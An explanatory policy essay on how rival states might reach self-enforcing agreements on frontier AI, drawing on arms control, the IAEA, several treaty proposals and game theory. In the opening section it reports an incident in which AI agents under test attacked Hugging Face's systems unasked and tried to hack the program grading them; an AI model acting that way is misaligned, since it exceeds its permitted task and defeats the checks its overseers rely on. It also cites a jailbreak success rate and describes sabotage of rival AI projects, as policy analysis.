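# International agreements on advanced AI that rest on self-interest: what arms control and the IAEA can and cannot teach

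## Why rivals might limit advanced AI without trusting each other

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, and the work of building them. These models converse in many languages, write computer code and make realistic images. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, compete to build the best ones, and their governments see the contest as a matter of national power. Researchers and company heads have proposed that the rivals agree on limits. Many of them, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have suggested following the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world.

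Proposals that account for rivals' distrust of each other try to make keeping an agreement better for each party than breaking it. Such an agreement is self-enforcing because the parties comply out of self-interest, even though no higher authority can compel them.

Companies train a model by running a vast number of calculations on specialised chips. The chips and calculations are together called "compute", and training runs are measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a hundred trillion trillion operations) in 2025, according to the summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. Work on that scale needs buildings full of chips, which is why so many proposals start from compute. The trained model is much harder to track because it is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies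 the weights has the model. LawAI, a legal research group, points out that a finished model is only computer code, which its holder can copy endlessly and for free.

### What the builders fear

The people who build frontier AI are unusually frank about its dangers. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading American developer, named three in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He had in mind a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps on their own) attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents, and nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack into the program that graded their work.

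Amodei conceded that nobody was harmed and that the damage was minimal. But he worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast comes from someone with a large stake in the industry, but the break-in itself is documented.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, raises the risk of a war between great powers as well as the risk of losing control of the AI. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A state that sees its rival getting close to such an advantage has a motive to strike first. The argument depends heavily on that assumption, so anyone who doubts that an AI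 system could decide a war should give this danger less weight.

### Why nobody slows down alone

Several of these builders have said they would like to go slower. At Davos in January 2026, in a conversation that the World Economic Forum published, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said a slightly slower pace might be good but would require coordination. Amodei said he too would prefer the longer timetable. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, he answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement with them.

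By July, after the Hugging Face break-in, Altman was also saying that developers might have to pace themselves (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). That month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own.

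Part of the pressure is financial. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and is boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in that position stands to lose a lot of money if it pauses and its competitors do not.

How much a country risks by slowing down alone depends on how far ahead it is. Hassabis said at Davos that Chinese technology was only months behind American, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). Amodei wants to gain an extra year or two for safety work. If Hassabis is right, a United States that paused alone for that long could end up behind. Alberto, in the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, disagreed, taking China to be too far behind for a Western slowdown to matter much. The disagreement is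 important because a country with a long lead can slow down somewhat and stay ahead without any agreement.

It is much less clear that governments also want to go slower. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. A government that really prefers winning the race to any joint slowdown has no reason to sign an agreement, however well designed. The case worth studying is a government that would accept a joint slowdown but races because it fears the other side will not stop.

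### The security dilemma

Scholars of international politics call that predicament the security dilemma, in which much of what one state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts it with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without making the neighbours less safe. A state that builds a navy to protect its shipping can also use it to raid its neighbours' coasts and cut off their trade.

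Before the First World War, British ministers believed the growing German fleet could only be meant for use against Britain. They tended to overlook that their own, larger fleet already put German trade and colonies at risk. Jervis agrees that the German navy was an anti-British instrument, but he argues that the British navy threatened Germany whether or not Britain intended it to. He concludes that states can end up worse off in this way even when all of them would be content with the status quo.

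American AI policy can be read in the same two ways. In a paper on competition with China up to 2028, Anthropic urges the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, mainly by keeping advanced chips out of Chinese laboratories. Anthropic presents the lead as a safety measure that would even help in talks with Chinese experts. To Beijing, the same measure looks like a rival's attempt to get permanently ahead in a technology that may decide wars. Even an offer to slow down can look like this. Alberto reports that when Amodei published his September essay, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The suspicion had some basis, since Amodei favours coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", as he put it two months later (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace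 the Frontier, Part 2*).

Jervis argues that fear of being cheated drives the security dilemma most strongly, and that this fear grows as the margin for error shrinks. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States was safe enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. Both sides wanted security but disagreed about how much harm a mistake would do. The current debate over whether America can safely pause AI development turns on much the same disagreement.

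### Trusting a leader, or arranging the incentives

One response is to find a good leader, whether a person, a company or a country, and trust them to behave well at the front of the race. Amodei calls his version for companies a "Race to the Top", in which a careful developer shows that responsible practice is possible and attracts recruits and customers by it, pushing other companies to copy it. He adds that this works better if the careful developer is in the lead. For countries, he argues that democracies have to stay ahead so that authoritarian states don't build powerful AI first.

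Karpf objects that the man warning about the race is currently winning it, and that the public should stop entrusting him with so much power. Rejecting this complaint about motives still leaves a problem, because Jervis's point about leaders applies even if they act in perfect good faith. However committed today's decision makers are, he writes, they "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path", because minds change and new people come to power. A rival may also disagree about who the good leader is. The Chinese government has no obvious reason to feel safer because the American company ahead of it is conscientious.

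The other response is to arrange rewards, penalties and checks so that even a selfish party complies. For example, if a girl and her brother both want the bigger piece of cake, she can cut and he can choose. Even if she is selfish, she will cut evenly because she expects him to take the bigger piece. But this works only if he can see both pieces and is free to take the one he likes. Otherwise, she could gain by cutting unevenly.

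So an arrangement between selfish parties still needs information about what each has done, and consequences that depend on that information. The children get both without effort. States have to create them, which usually means revealing some secrets and spending money, and they have to find someone willing to impose the penalty. They also still need some trust, since they must be able to rely on the inspectors and their instruments.

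Actual proposals often mix the two responses. Amodei's first step is to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to each company so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. He calls this the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable. His Race to the Top also works partly through self-interest, since companies copy the careful one to win staff and customers. So far, neither gives a government in Beijing or Washington a reason to hold back.

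### What the IAEA is

The IAEA, an intergovernmental agency founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under its safeguards, states declare what material they hold, keep accounts of it, and let inspectors compare the accounts with what is on site. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, stresses that the agency can do little beyond this. It has no army and cannot force its way into a country. It evaluates evidence and reports violations to its member states and the United Nations Security Council, which decide on any punishment.

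The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the IAEA are separate, though people often speak of them as one thing. The treaty, in force since 1970, is a set of promises between states, and the IAEA carries out inspections under it. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, an exchange that can be called access for restraint. Five states that already had the bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep it for the time being but had a duty to negotiate towards disarmament.

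The arms-control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, limited weapons that both countries already had. For a long time, each watched the other mainly with its own satellites and sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. This shaped what they could agree on. The 1963 test-ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where others could detect them from a distance, but allowed them underground. The SALT agreements of the 1970s capped missiles, which satellites could count.

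The difference matters for proposals for an "IAEA for AI", meaning any international agency that would set standards for advanced AI and inspect developers to check that they comply. Most such plans are pointless unless they bind the United States and China, the two strongest AI powers. The IAEA does its most intrusive work in countries that have no nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers let it inspect only the civilian sites they choose to offer. Putting inspectors inside the leading American and Chinese data centres would therefore mean using the IAEA's methods in a treaty between superpowers, and the IAEA's record is not evidence that this would work.

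### Joining, checking and punishing

Debates about AI agreements often conflate three questions: why a party would join, how the others would check that it complies (verification), and what they would do if it cheated (enforcement). An agreement can succeed on one and fail on another. In Wasil's best example, the ban on chemical weapons, verification worked but enforcement failed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a body similar to the IAEA, carries out the inspections. In 2021 its members found Syria in violation of the ban and suspended some of its privileges. Russia, which can veto Security Council decisions, supported Syria, and stricter measures did not go ahead.

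AI already presents difficulties with joining, verification and enforcement. The *Global Times* reaction illustrates the difficulty with joining, because a state that sees an agreement as a way to keep it in second place will stay out, however good the inspectors are. Verification is hard because, as the *New Indian Express* piece observes, a data centre training a more powerful model looks from the outside exactly like one answering questions about recipes. Nobody has yet explained who would enforce an agreement by penalising the United States or China, each of which has a veto in the Security Council.

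The answers also depend on one another. A government that expects cheating to go unnoticed has less reason to join. Detection helps little if it comes after a violator has built what the agreement forbids, so the time needed to build it matters as much as the quality of the sensors.

### Where evidence can come from

Answering these questions takes several kinds of evidence. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps most with joining and enforcement. It can show which gains, losses and chances of detection would keep a selfish party to its word, but not what a particular government actually stands to gain or lose. The early history of the nuclear bargain can suggest why hostile powers came to accept inspection. The records of Iraq, North Korea, South Africa and Iran show what inspectors caught, what they missed, and how other states responded.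 Because four countries are a small sample, comparisons across dozens of treaties are also useful, but they make it hard to tell whether a treaty changed what states did, since states may prefer to sign treaties that require only what they already intended to do.

Almost all of that evidence predates frontier AI, so how well it applies depends on how closely chips and model weights resemble uranium and bombs. The comparison can still be useful where they differ. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and found that much of their value did not rest on similarity. In her view, we also learn something when we discover that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Engineers can test whether a particular check on chips or data centres works, but not whether a government would let inspectors install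 it. The most direct evidence on that is how states and companies have behaved. This evidence is recent and still thin, and it comes mostly from promises that nobody has yet had a strong reason to break.

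## What has been proposed, and whose self-interest each proposal relies on

Proposals for an agreement on frontier AI give governments different reasons to keep it. Some rely on offers of access to the technology, and others on threats to cut off chips or export markets. Still others rely on a shared fear of superintelligence, or on each state's fear that a rival will sabotage its projects. An opposing view is that democracies should secure a lead before they negotiate. Each motive works better on some states than on others. A country that cannot build frontier models may give up a good deal to use American ones, while China, which builds its own, would give up much less.

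### Access for those who follow the rules

OpenAI has called for an IAEA for AI since May 2023, but its proposal has changed. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two co-founders proposed an international authority over every project above a certain level of capability or compute. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they released their models. The founders also suggested that governments could merge the leading projects into one, or that everyone could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. Companies would comply voluntarily at first, and national laws would follow. The founders did not explain what a state would gain by admitting inspectors.

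Altman repeated the idea at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying the world may need "something like an IAEA" that can respond quickly as circumstances change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In a post on 8 June, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and called for an international organisation that could coordinate action among developers, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The Hugging Face break-in happened a month later, so it cannot explain the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* points to some tension in the post, which also named an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's main goals. Such a system would speed up the work that the new organisation might have to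 slow down.

Writing in the *Financial Times* on 1 July, Altman proposed a forum led by the United States that would set standards, provide impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. He named the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models for the forum, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The reward for countries that adopt the standards would be stable access to the most advanced AI models, according to ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* (2026). *Σαμ Άλτμαν* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, adds that companies in those countries would have to pass regular certification to keep their access. A country or company that broke the rules would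 lose access.

In September, Pachocki asked laboratories to slow down voluntarily until the industry has safety standards, and asked governments to coordinate, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed making national and international standards compatible, with common ways of measuring AI systems and reporting incidents. The company again wanted the US government in charge, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026), published the week the UN General Assembly was due to discuss AI.

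Altman's offer should appeal to a country with no frontier developer of its own. It gives China and the United States, the two states that matter most, much less reason to comply. China would lose little if the forum cut it off from American models, and the United States cannot lose access to models that its own companies make. The forum would also be in a weak position to punish laboratories for racing unsafely, though Altman says it could restrain them, because the laboratories supply the models it offers as a reward. OpenAI would benefit from the offer too, since a country that gets access is likely to become its customer.

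Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at LawAI, had made a related proposal in *Chips for Peace* (2024), whose title echoes Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. He asks the United States and its allies to regulate frontier AI at home and to share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also coordinate to stop non-members from undercutting them, using their control over the supply of advanced chips. National regulators would do most of the checking. Other countries would have reason to join because those outside would miss the shared benefits and might find it harder to buy chips.

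### Whether an agency has anything to offer

The IAEA can offer help in exchange for restraint because nuclear technology is hard to obtain. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear weapons at the nonprofit Longview Philanthropy, said in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023) that most states are keen on the agency because it helps them with everything from radiotherapy to building power plants. He doubted that AI needed an equivalent, since he saw no clear market failure that would stop AI's benefits from spreading. If a government can buy what an AI agency would offer, it has no reason to accept inspectors in return.

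Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, gave CyberScoop a possible answer, which is to make access scarce first. Governments would control where advanced chips go, license the data centres that train models, and monitor who trains very capable ones. Countries that joined would get easier access to those models for peaceful purposes such as scientific discovery. Developers can enforce this because they keep their best models on their own computers, where they can watch what customers do and cut them off. Scharre admitted that the arrangement is fragile, since one person can end it by leaking the model. O'Keefe's plan contains another answer, which is to help countries that would not benefit by default, since markets tend to neglect customers who cannot pay.

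This scarcity was hypothetical in 2023 but has since become real. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models and brought Fable 5 back about three weeks later. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI agreed to release its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, to government-approved partners first. Foreign governments have now seen that Washington can suddenly end their access, so a guarantee of stable access has some value.

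This weakens Robichaud's objection considerably, at least for the most capable models. It also makes the bargain less attractive than the nuclear one. The IAEA helps countries do things they could not do alone, whereas Altman's forum would partly offer relief from a restriction the United States imposed. A government in that position might sign, but it would also look for another supplier. Chinese laboratories often publish their models' weights, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that the best American systems are at least several months ahead of theirs. It adds that Chinese companies now seem to be keeping their best models private. As long as a country can download a free model that meets its needs, it will not accept much inspection to get the newest one.

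### Closing markets and chip supplies to outsiders

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries whose regulation of AI meets a minimum standard, leaving each government to police its own companies. Members would refuse imports from uncertified countries if AI was used to make them, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Civil aviation and the fight against money laundering already work somewhat like this. International bodies assess national regulators, and countries that fail suffer commercially.

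The threat of trade restrictions can put pressure on China, even though it has its own models, because it sells to the whole world. But as companies use AI to make more goods, a ban on goods made with uncertified AI would become a ban on most of a country's exports. Importers would be reluctant to impose that on an economy as large as China's, because it would be costly for other countries too and Beijing could retaliate. The plan also leaves out military AI, where the security dilemma is worst.

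*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) relies on chips alone, because so few companies can make them. Belfield writes that each of the sensitive goods controlled by nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

Belfield's plan starts with national law. A company that wanted to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to tell its government first, and later also submit a risk assessment and win approval. If it refused, it could not accumulate the chips for the run. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share benefits. What Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement would penalise countries without a certified system of regulation by barring them from importing the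 most advanced chips. To stop smuggling, officials would register every such chip under a unique identity, record each change of owner, and carry out random audits.

Belfield concedes that his plan would lose much of its purpose if developers no longer needed ever more chips to make better models. Trager's own proposal uses trade restrictions, but he told CyberScoop that he was sceptical of "grand visions for what export restrictions can do". President Truman and many of his aides convinced themselves that the Soviet Union would need decades to build an atomic bomb, but it took only a few years.

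Chips probably still give outsiders some leverage over China. The United States already restricts their sale, and an analysis cited in Anthropic's paper predicts that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. An offer to reopen the supply would therefore be very valuable to Beijing. But the threat of exclusion only makes a country comply if the country expects compliance to restore its access. Belfield's proposal gives Beijing little reason to expect that, because its joint project between the United States, its allies and companies leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. Many Americans also want to withhold chips however well China regulates its companies.

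### A halt out of shared fear

Other proposals assume that governments will hold back because they fear what AI could do to them. Several groups have drafted treaties on this basis. An early example is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The most detailed draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, appears in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

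One proposal is to halt the development of superintelligence until researchers can show that they know how to build it safely, which might take decades. Its proponents argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone, including its builders. A government that cheated and built one first would then die with everyone else, so keeping the agreement would be in its own interest. They add that even a leader who puts the chance of extinction at only 10 percent should want to stop.

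The draft measures chips against the H100, a widely used Nvidia model. It contains these main limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Only approved methods; US and Chinese inspectors on site must both agree in writing |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
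| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

Scher and colleagues calculate that a run of 10^22 FLOP would keep 16 H100s busy for about a week. At that speed, a run at the banned level of 10^24 FLOP would take about two years, so they are willing to leave smaller clusters unmonitored. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computing as the draft would permit, and the largest runs of 2025 probably took a hundred times the permitted amount. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The 2026 conference version keeps the same thresholds.

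A limit on computing would not work for long by itself, because developers keep finding better training methods. The computing they need to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, in about four years a training run at the ceiling would produce a model as good as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading training across many small sites. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. They say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that they see no alternative.

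According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft gives states 120 days to move every large cluster into declared facilities. They would also have to track new chips from the factory onwards and report planned transfers 14 days ahead. Members could own large clusters under supervision, but other countries could not get them. Inspectors may demand entry to a suspected hidden site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. Punishments for a violator start with closer monitoring, confiscated chips and sanctions. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, during which the others may make sure it does not keep the means to build a superintelligence.

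An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed an international agency with a council of 15 states. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats, other countries would elect the remaining ten members, and a simple majority of the council could order an inspection of a suspected site. The later draft instead gives control to the United States and China, at least at first. A technical body still collects declarations and monitors chips, but it must report everything it learns to both governments, which also use their own intelligence services to check each other.

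This is more realistic about what China and the United States would accept, but it creates a serious weakness. Both governments have to agree before inspectors can visit a suspected site, so either can block an inspection of its own territory. The stated model for these inspections is the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it. A finding of guilt against either government would also need that government's own vote. Each country would therefore have to rely on its own spies, on inspectors at the declared sites, and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft promises asylum.

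Anthropic has also said that a pause might be good. In a June 2026 report, which Goldstein discusses for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the company wrote that several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. It acknowledged that earlier arms-control systems took decades to build and that developers can hide a training run far more easily than a missile silo. It also warned that whoever keeps going while others pause "could inherit the lead".

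Anthropic and MIRI disagree about what a party would gain by cheating successfully. MIRI believes the result would be extinction, so fear does much to deter cheating, and inspection mainly reassures everyone that nobody has been foolish. If Anthropic is right that the cheat could come out ahead, every party has a strong reason to break the agreement, and only very good verification can keep it in place. Nobody can settle this by experiment, and leaders can act on beliefs that are wrong. A president who thinks his own engineers can control a superintelligence will expect to gain from building one, whatever MIRI says.

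Goldstein thinks Anthropic's list of difficulties leaves out the biggest one, which is securing China's participation. He writes that the word "China" never appears in its analysis of how to manage the transition, and that a global pause is unachievable without Beijing. He believes China has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American lead, though he offers no evidence for that motive. The *Global Times* makes the reverse accusation about Amodei, and each accusation makes the other side's offers harder to accept. Goldstein still thinks the effort may be necessary.

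Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in a June 2026 essay for Persuasion that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building a technology that could overpower every government's security forces. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home, then build a coalition that would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build it. He thinks time is short because better algorithms and chips could reduce the resources needed to build superintelligence until monitoring becomes impossible.

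Trager told CyberScoop that major powers have never agreed to limit a technology they saw as very important for their security when they had no military substitute for it. If he is right, history gives little support to the hope for a halt. Abecassis, one of MIRI's authors, instead compares the agreement to the defensive coalitions that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. For that comparison to fit, governments would have to come to see superintelligence as an enemy rather than as a weapon, which is how Trager's comparison treats it. Scher and colleagues admit that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to sign. They hope that a better understanding of the risks will change that, and they suggest starting with smaller steps such as sharing information and giving notice of large training runs.

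In 2023, OpenAI's founders rejected a halt, arguing that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime and that even this might fail. MIRI's draft supports the first part of that argument, since it would require close monitoring of chips and researchers. The authors accept that governments could abuse such powers, but they expect worse from a race that leaves a handful of people in control of a superintelligence.

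### Sabotage as a deterrent

MIRI's draft allows a member to use force if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence, and other measures have failed or time is too short. The member may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. It has to explain publicly what it is doing and stop once the danger is over. The other members promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation or retaliate. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences. It is very hard to imagine the United States or China keeping that promise if a rival destroyed its most valuable data centres.

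In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter each other from seeking sole control of a superintelligence, even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They reason that a state with sole control could dominate all the others, and that its rivals would rather wreck the project than let this happen. Every government knows this, so none should try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

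*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how a country could escalate its attacks on a rival's AI project. It would begin by spying, then use insiders or hackers to corrupt the training quietly. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and in the worst case strike the building itself. According to the paper, such a strike would rarely be needed, because AI projects are easy to sabotage by gentler means. To make the standoff more stable, the paper recommends that governments make clear how they would escalate and build large data centres away from cities. It combines this deterrence with controls that keep chips and model weights from terrorists, and with investment in each country's own strength.

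*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND Corporation paper, argues that the Cold War is a misleading parallel for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Nuclear deterrence threatened a state with retaliation after it attacked, whereas under MAIM a state would attack first to stop a rival's research. This looks more like the preventive strike on the Soviet nuclear programme that the United States never carried out. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) adds that governments cannot see each other's progress well enough, so they might miss the project that mattered or attack one that posed no danger.

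In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja reply that deterrence does not need perfect knowledge, that spies can learn a good deal about projects of this size, and that the alternatives are worse. They also suggest treating it as a warning sign when AI systems take over AI research and begin to improve themselves with little human help.

The critics are right that this is a weak foundation for peace, and the warning sign has become harder to use since 2025. Goldstein reports that AI models now write 80 percent of Anthropic's code. That is well short of an AI that improves itself unaided, but developers are moving towards one in small steps, and a rival may never be able to name the day they reached it. Katzke and Futerman's warning about war also applies, since a government that expects sabotage has reason to hide its project or to hurry. A more modest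 version of the argument still holds. A state that tries to win the race outright has to consider what a frightened rival might do, and that gives even the leader some reason to negotiate.

### A lead first, and talks afterwards

Anthropic's paper on 2028 recommends the opposite order, in which democracies get well ahead and only then seek terms. The company wrote it three weeks before its report on a possible pause. The paper argues that whoever builds the most capable systems will shape the rules for everyone, and that the Chinese Communist Party would use such systems to automate repression at home and strengthen its army. Its plan for a lead of 12 to 24 months includes chip controls, faster adoption of AI by democracies, and action against "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one.

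Anthropic also argues that a clear leader has time to be careful about safety. When two countries are level, it says, companies feel more pressure to release models without precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate in case they fall behind. Anthropic supports this with evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. An American government test found that one DeepSeek model obeyed 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

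Those figures are a good reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but they don't show that an American lead would produce an agreement. Anthropic describes the contest as having no finish line. If so, there is no obvious point at which the leader could slow down and use its lead to be more careful. The leading companies would also still be competing with each other. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A longer lead would give more time, but the one or two extra years of safety work that Amodei wants would use up most or all of it.

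Chip controls could make China more or less willing to sign. A country that is losing has reason to welcome a limit on the winner, and Anthropic expects the most productive talks when the American advantage is large. But more years of controls could also deepen Beijing's suspicion that any agreement was meant to keep it behind. Belfield's plan at least states that a country can get out of the chip controls by accepting inspection, while Anthropic's plan would not restore China's access to chips whatever China did about safety.

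### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who joins | What it limits | What members gain | Who inspects | What a violator loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's forum (2026) | Willing countries and companies, led by the US | AI that fails agreed safety standards | Stable access to the best models | The forum, with regular certification of companies | Access to the models |
| Chips for Peace (2024) | The US and its allies first | Frontier AI that fails national safety rules | A share in the benefits of safe AI | Mainly national regulators | Shared benefits and chip supplies |
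| Certification of countries (2023) | Any country that meets the standard | Poorly regulated civilian AI | Open export markets | An international body that assesses national regulators | Export markets, possibly chips |
| Secure Chips Agreement (2024) | Countries with certified regulation | Unsafe or secret frontier training | Advanced chips | National regulators and an International AI Agency | Chip imports |
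| MIRI's halt (2025) | The US and China, then everyone else | Training above 10^24 FLOP, some research, unmonitored chips | Protection from anyone's superintelligence; continued use of existing AI | US and Chinese inspectors, a technical body, intelligence services | Chips and trade, and in the end the data centre |
| Deterrence by sabotage (2025) | Nobody has to sign | Any state's bid for dominance through AI | No rival can dominate them | Intelligence services | The project |
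| A democratic lead (2026) | The US and its allies; China stays outside | China's access to chips and American models | A lead of 12 to 24 months | Export-control authorities | No agreement to violate; China goes without the chips in any case |

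## What game theory says about when selfish parties keep an agreement

Each proposal in the table above assumes that some reward or threat will outweigh the temptation to cheat. Game theory can show how large that reward or threat has to be. A game theorist uses a number, called a payoff, to represent how much each party values each possible outcome, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice. An agreement is self-enforcing when keeping it is a Nash equilibrium.

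### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think that rivals cannot stop racing usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. RAND researchers developed it in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In the dilemma, police catch two partners in crime, and each can stay silent or betray the other in the hope of going free. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both betray than if they both stay silent.

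Cooperation is easier to sustain in the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare goes hungry. As long as each expects the other to stay, neither has a reason to leave.

Here are one country's payoffs if the AI race resembles each game:

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
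|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races while the rival holds back | 5 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The two games differ only in the payoff for racing against a rival that holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma this payoff is 5, so a country that expects its rival to hold back would rather race and get 5 than hold back and get 3. If it expects its rival to race, it would also race, to get 1 rather than 0. In the stag hunt the payoff is only 2, perhaps because a hastily built superintelligence might destroy the winner too. Each country then does best by making the same choice it expects from its rival.

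In a stag hunt, whether a selfish country holds back depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. If it puts that probability at p, holding back is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is at least as good once p reaches one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 1 + 4p, which is more than 3p whatever the value of p.

An agreement therefore needs different provisions in each game. In a stag hunt, it may be enough for inspectors to show each government that the other has stopped racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, knowing this makes racing even more tempting, so governments also need a way to punish cheating.

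Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They say racing risks war, loss of control and harm to liberal democracy, and conclude that a state that puts its survival first should prefer that nobody race. Whether this follows depends on how bad those dangers are compared with losing the race.

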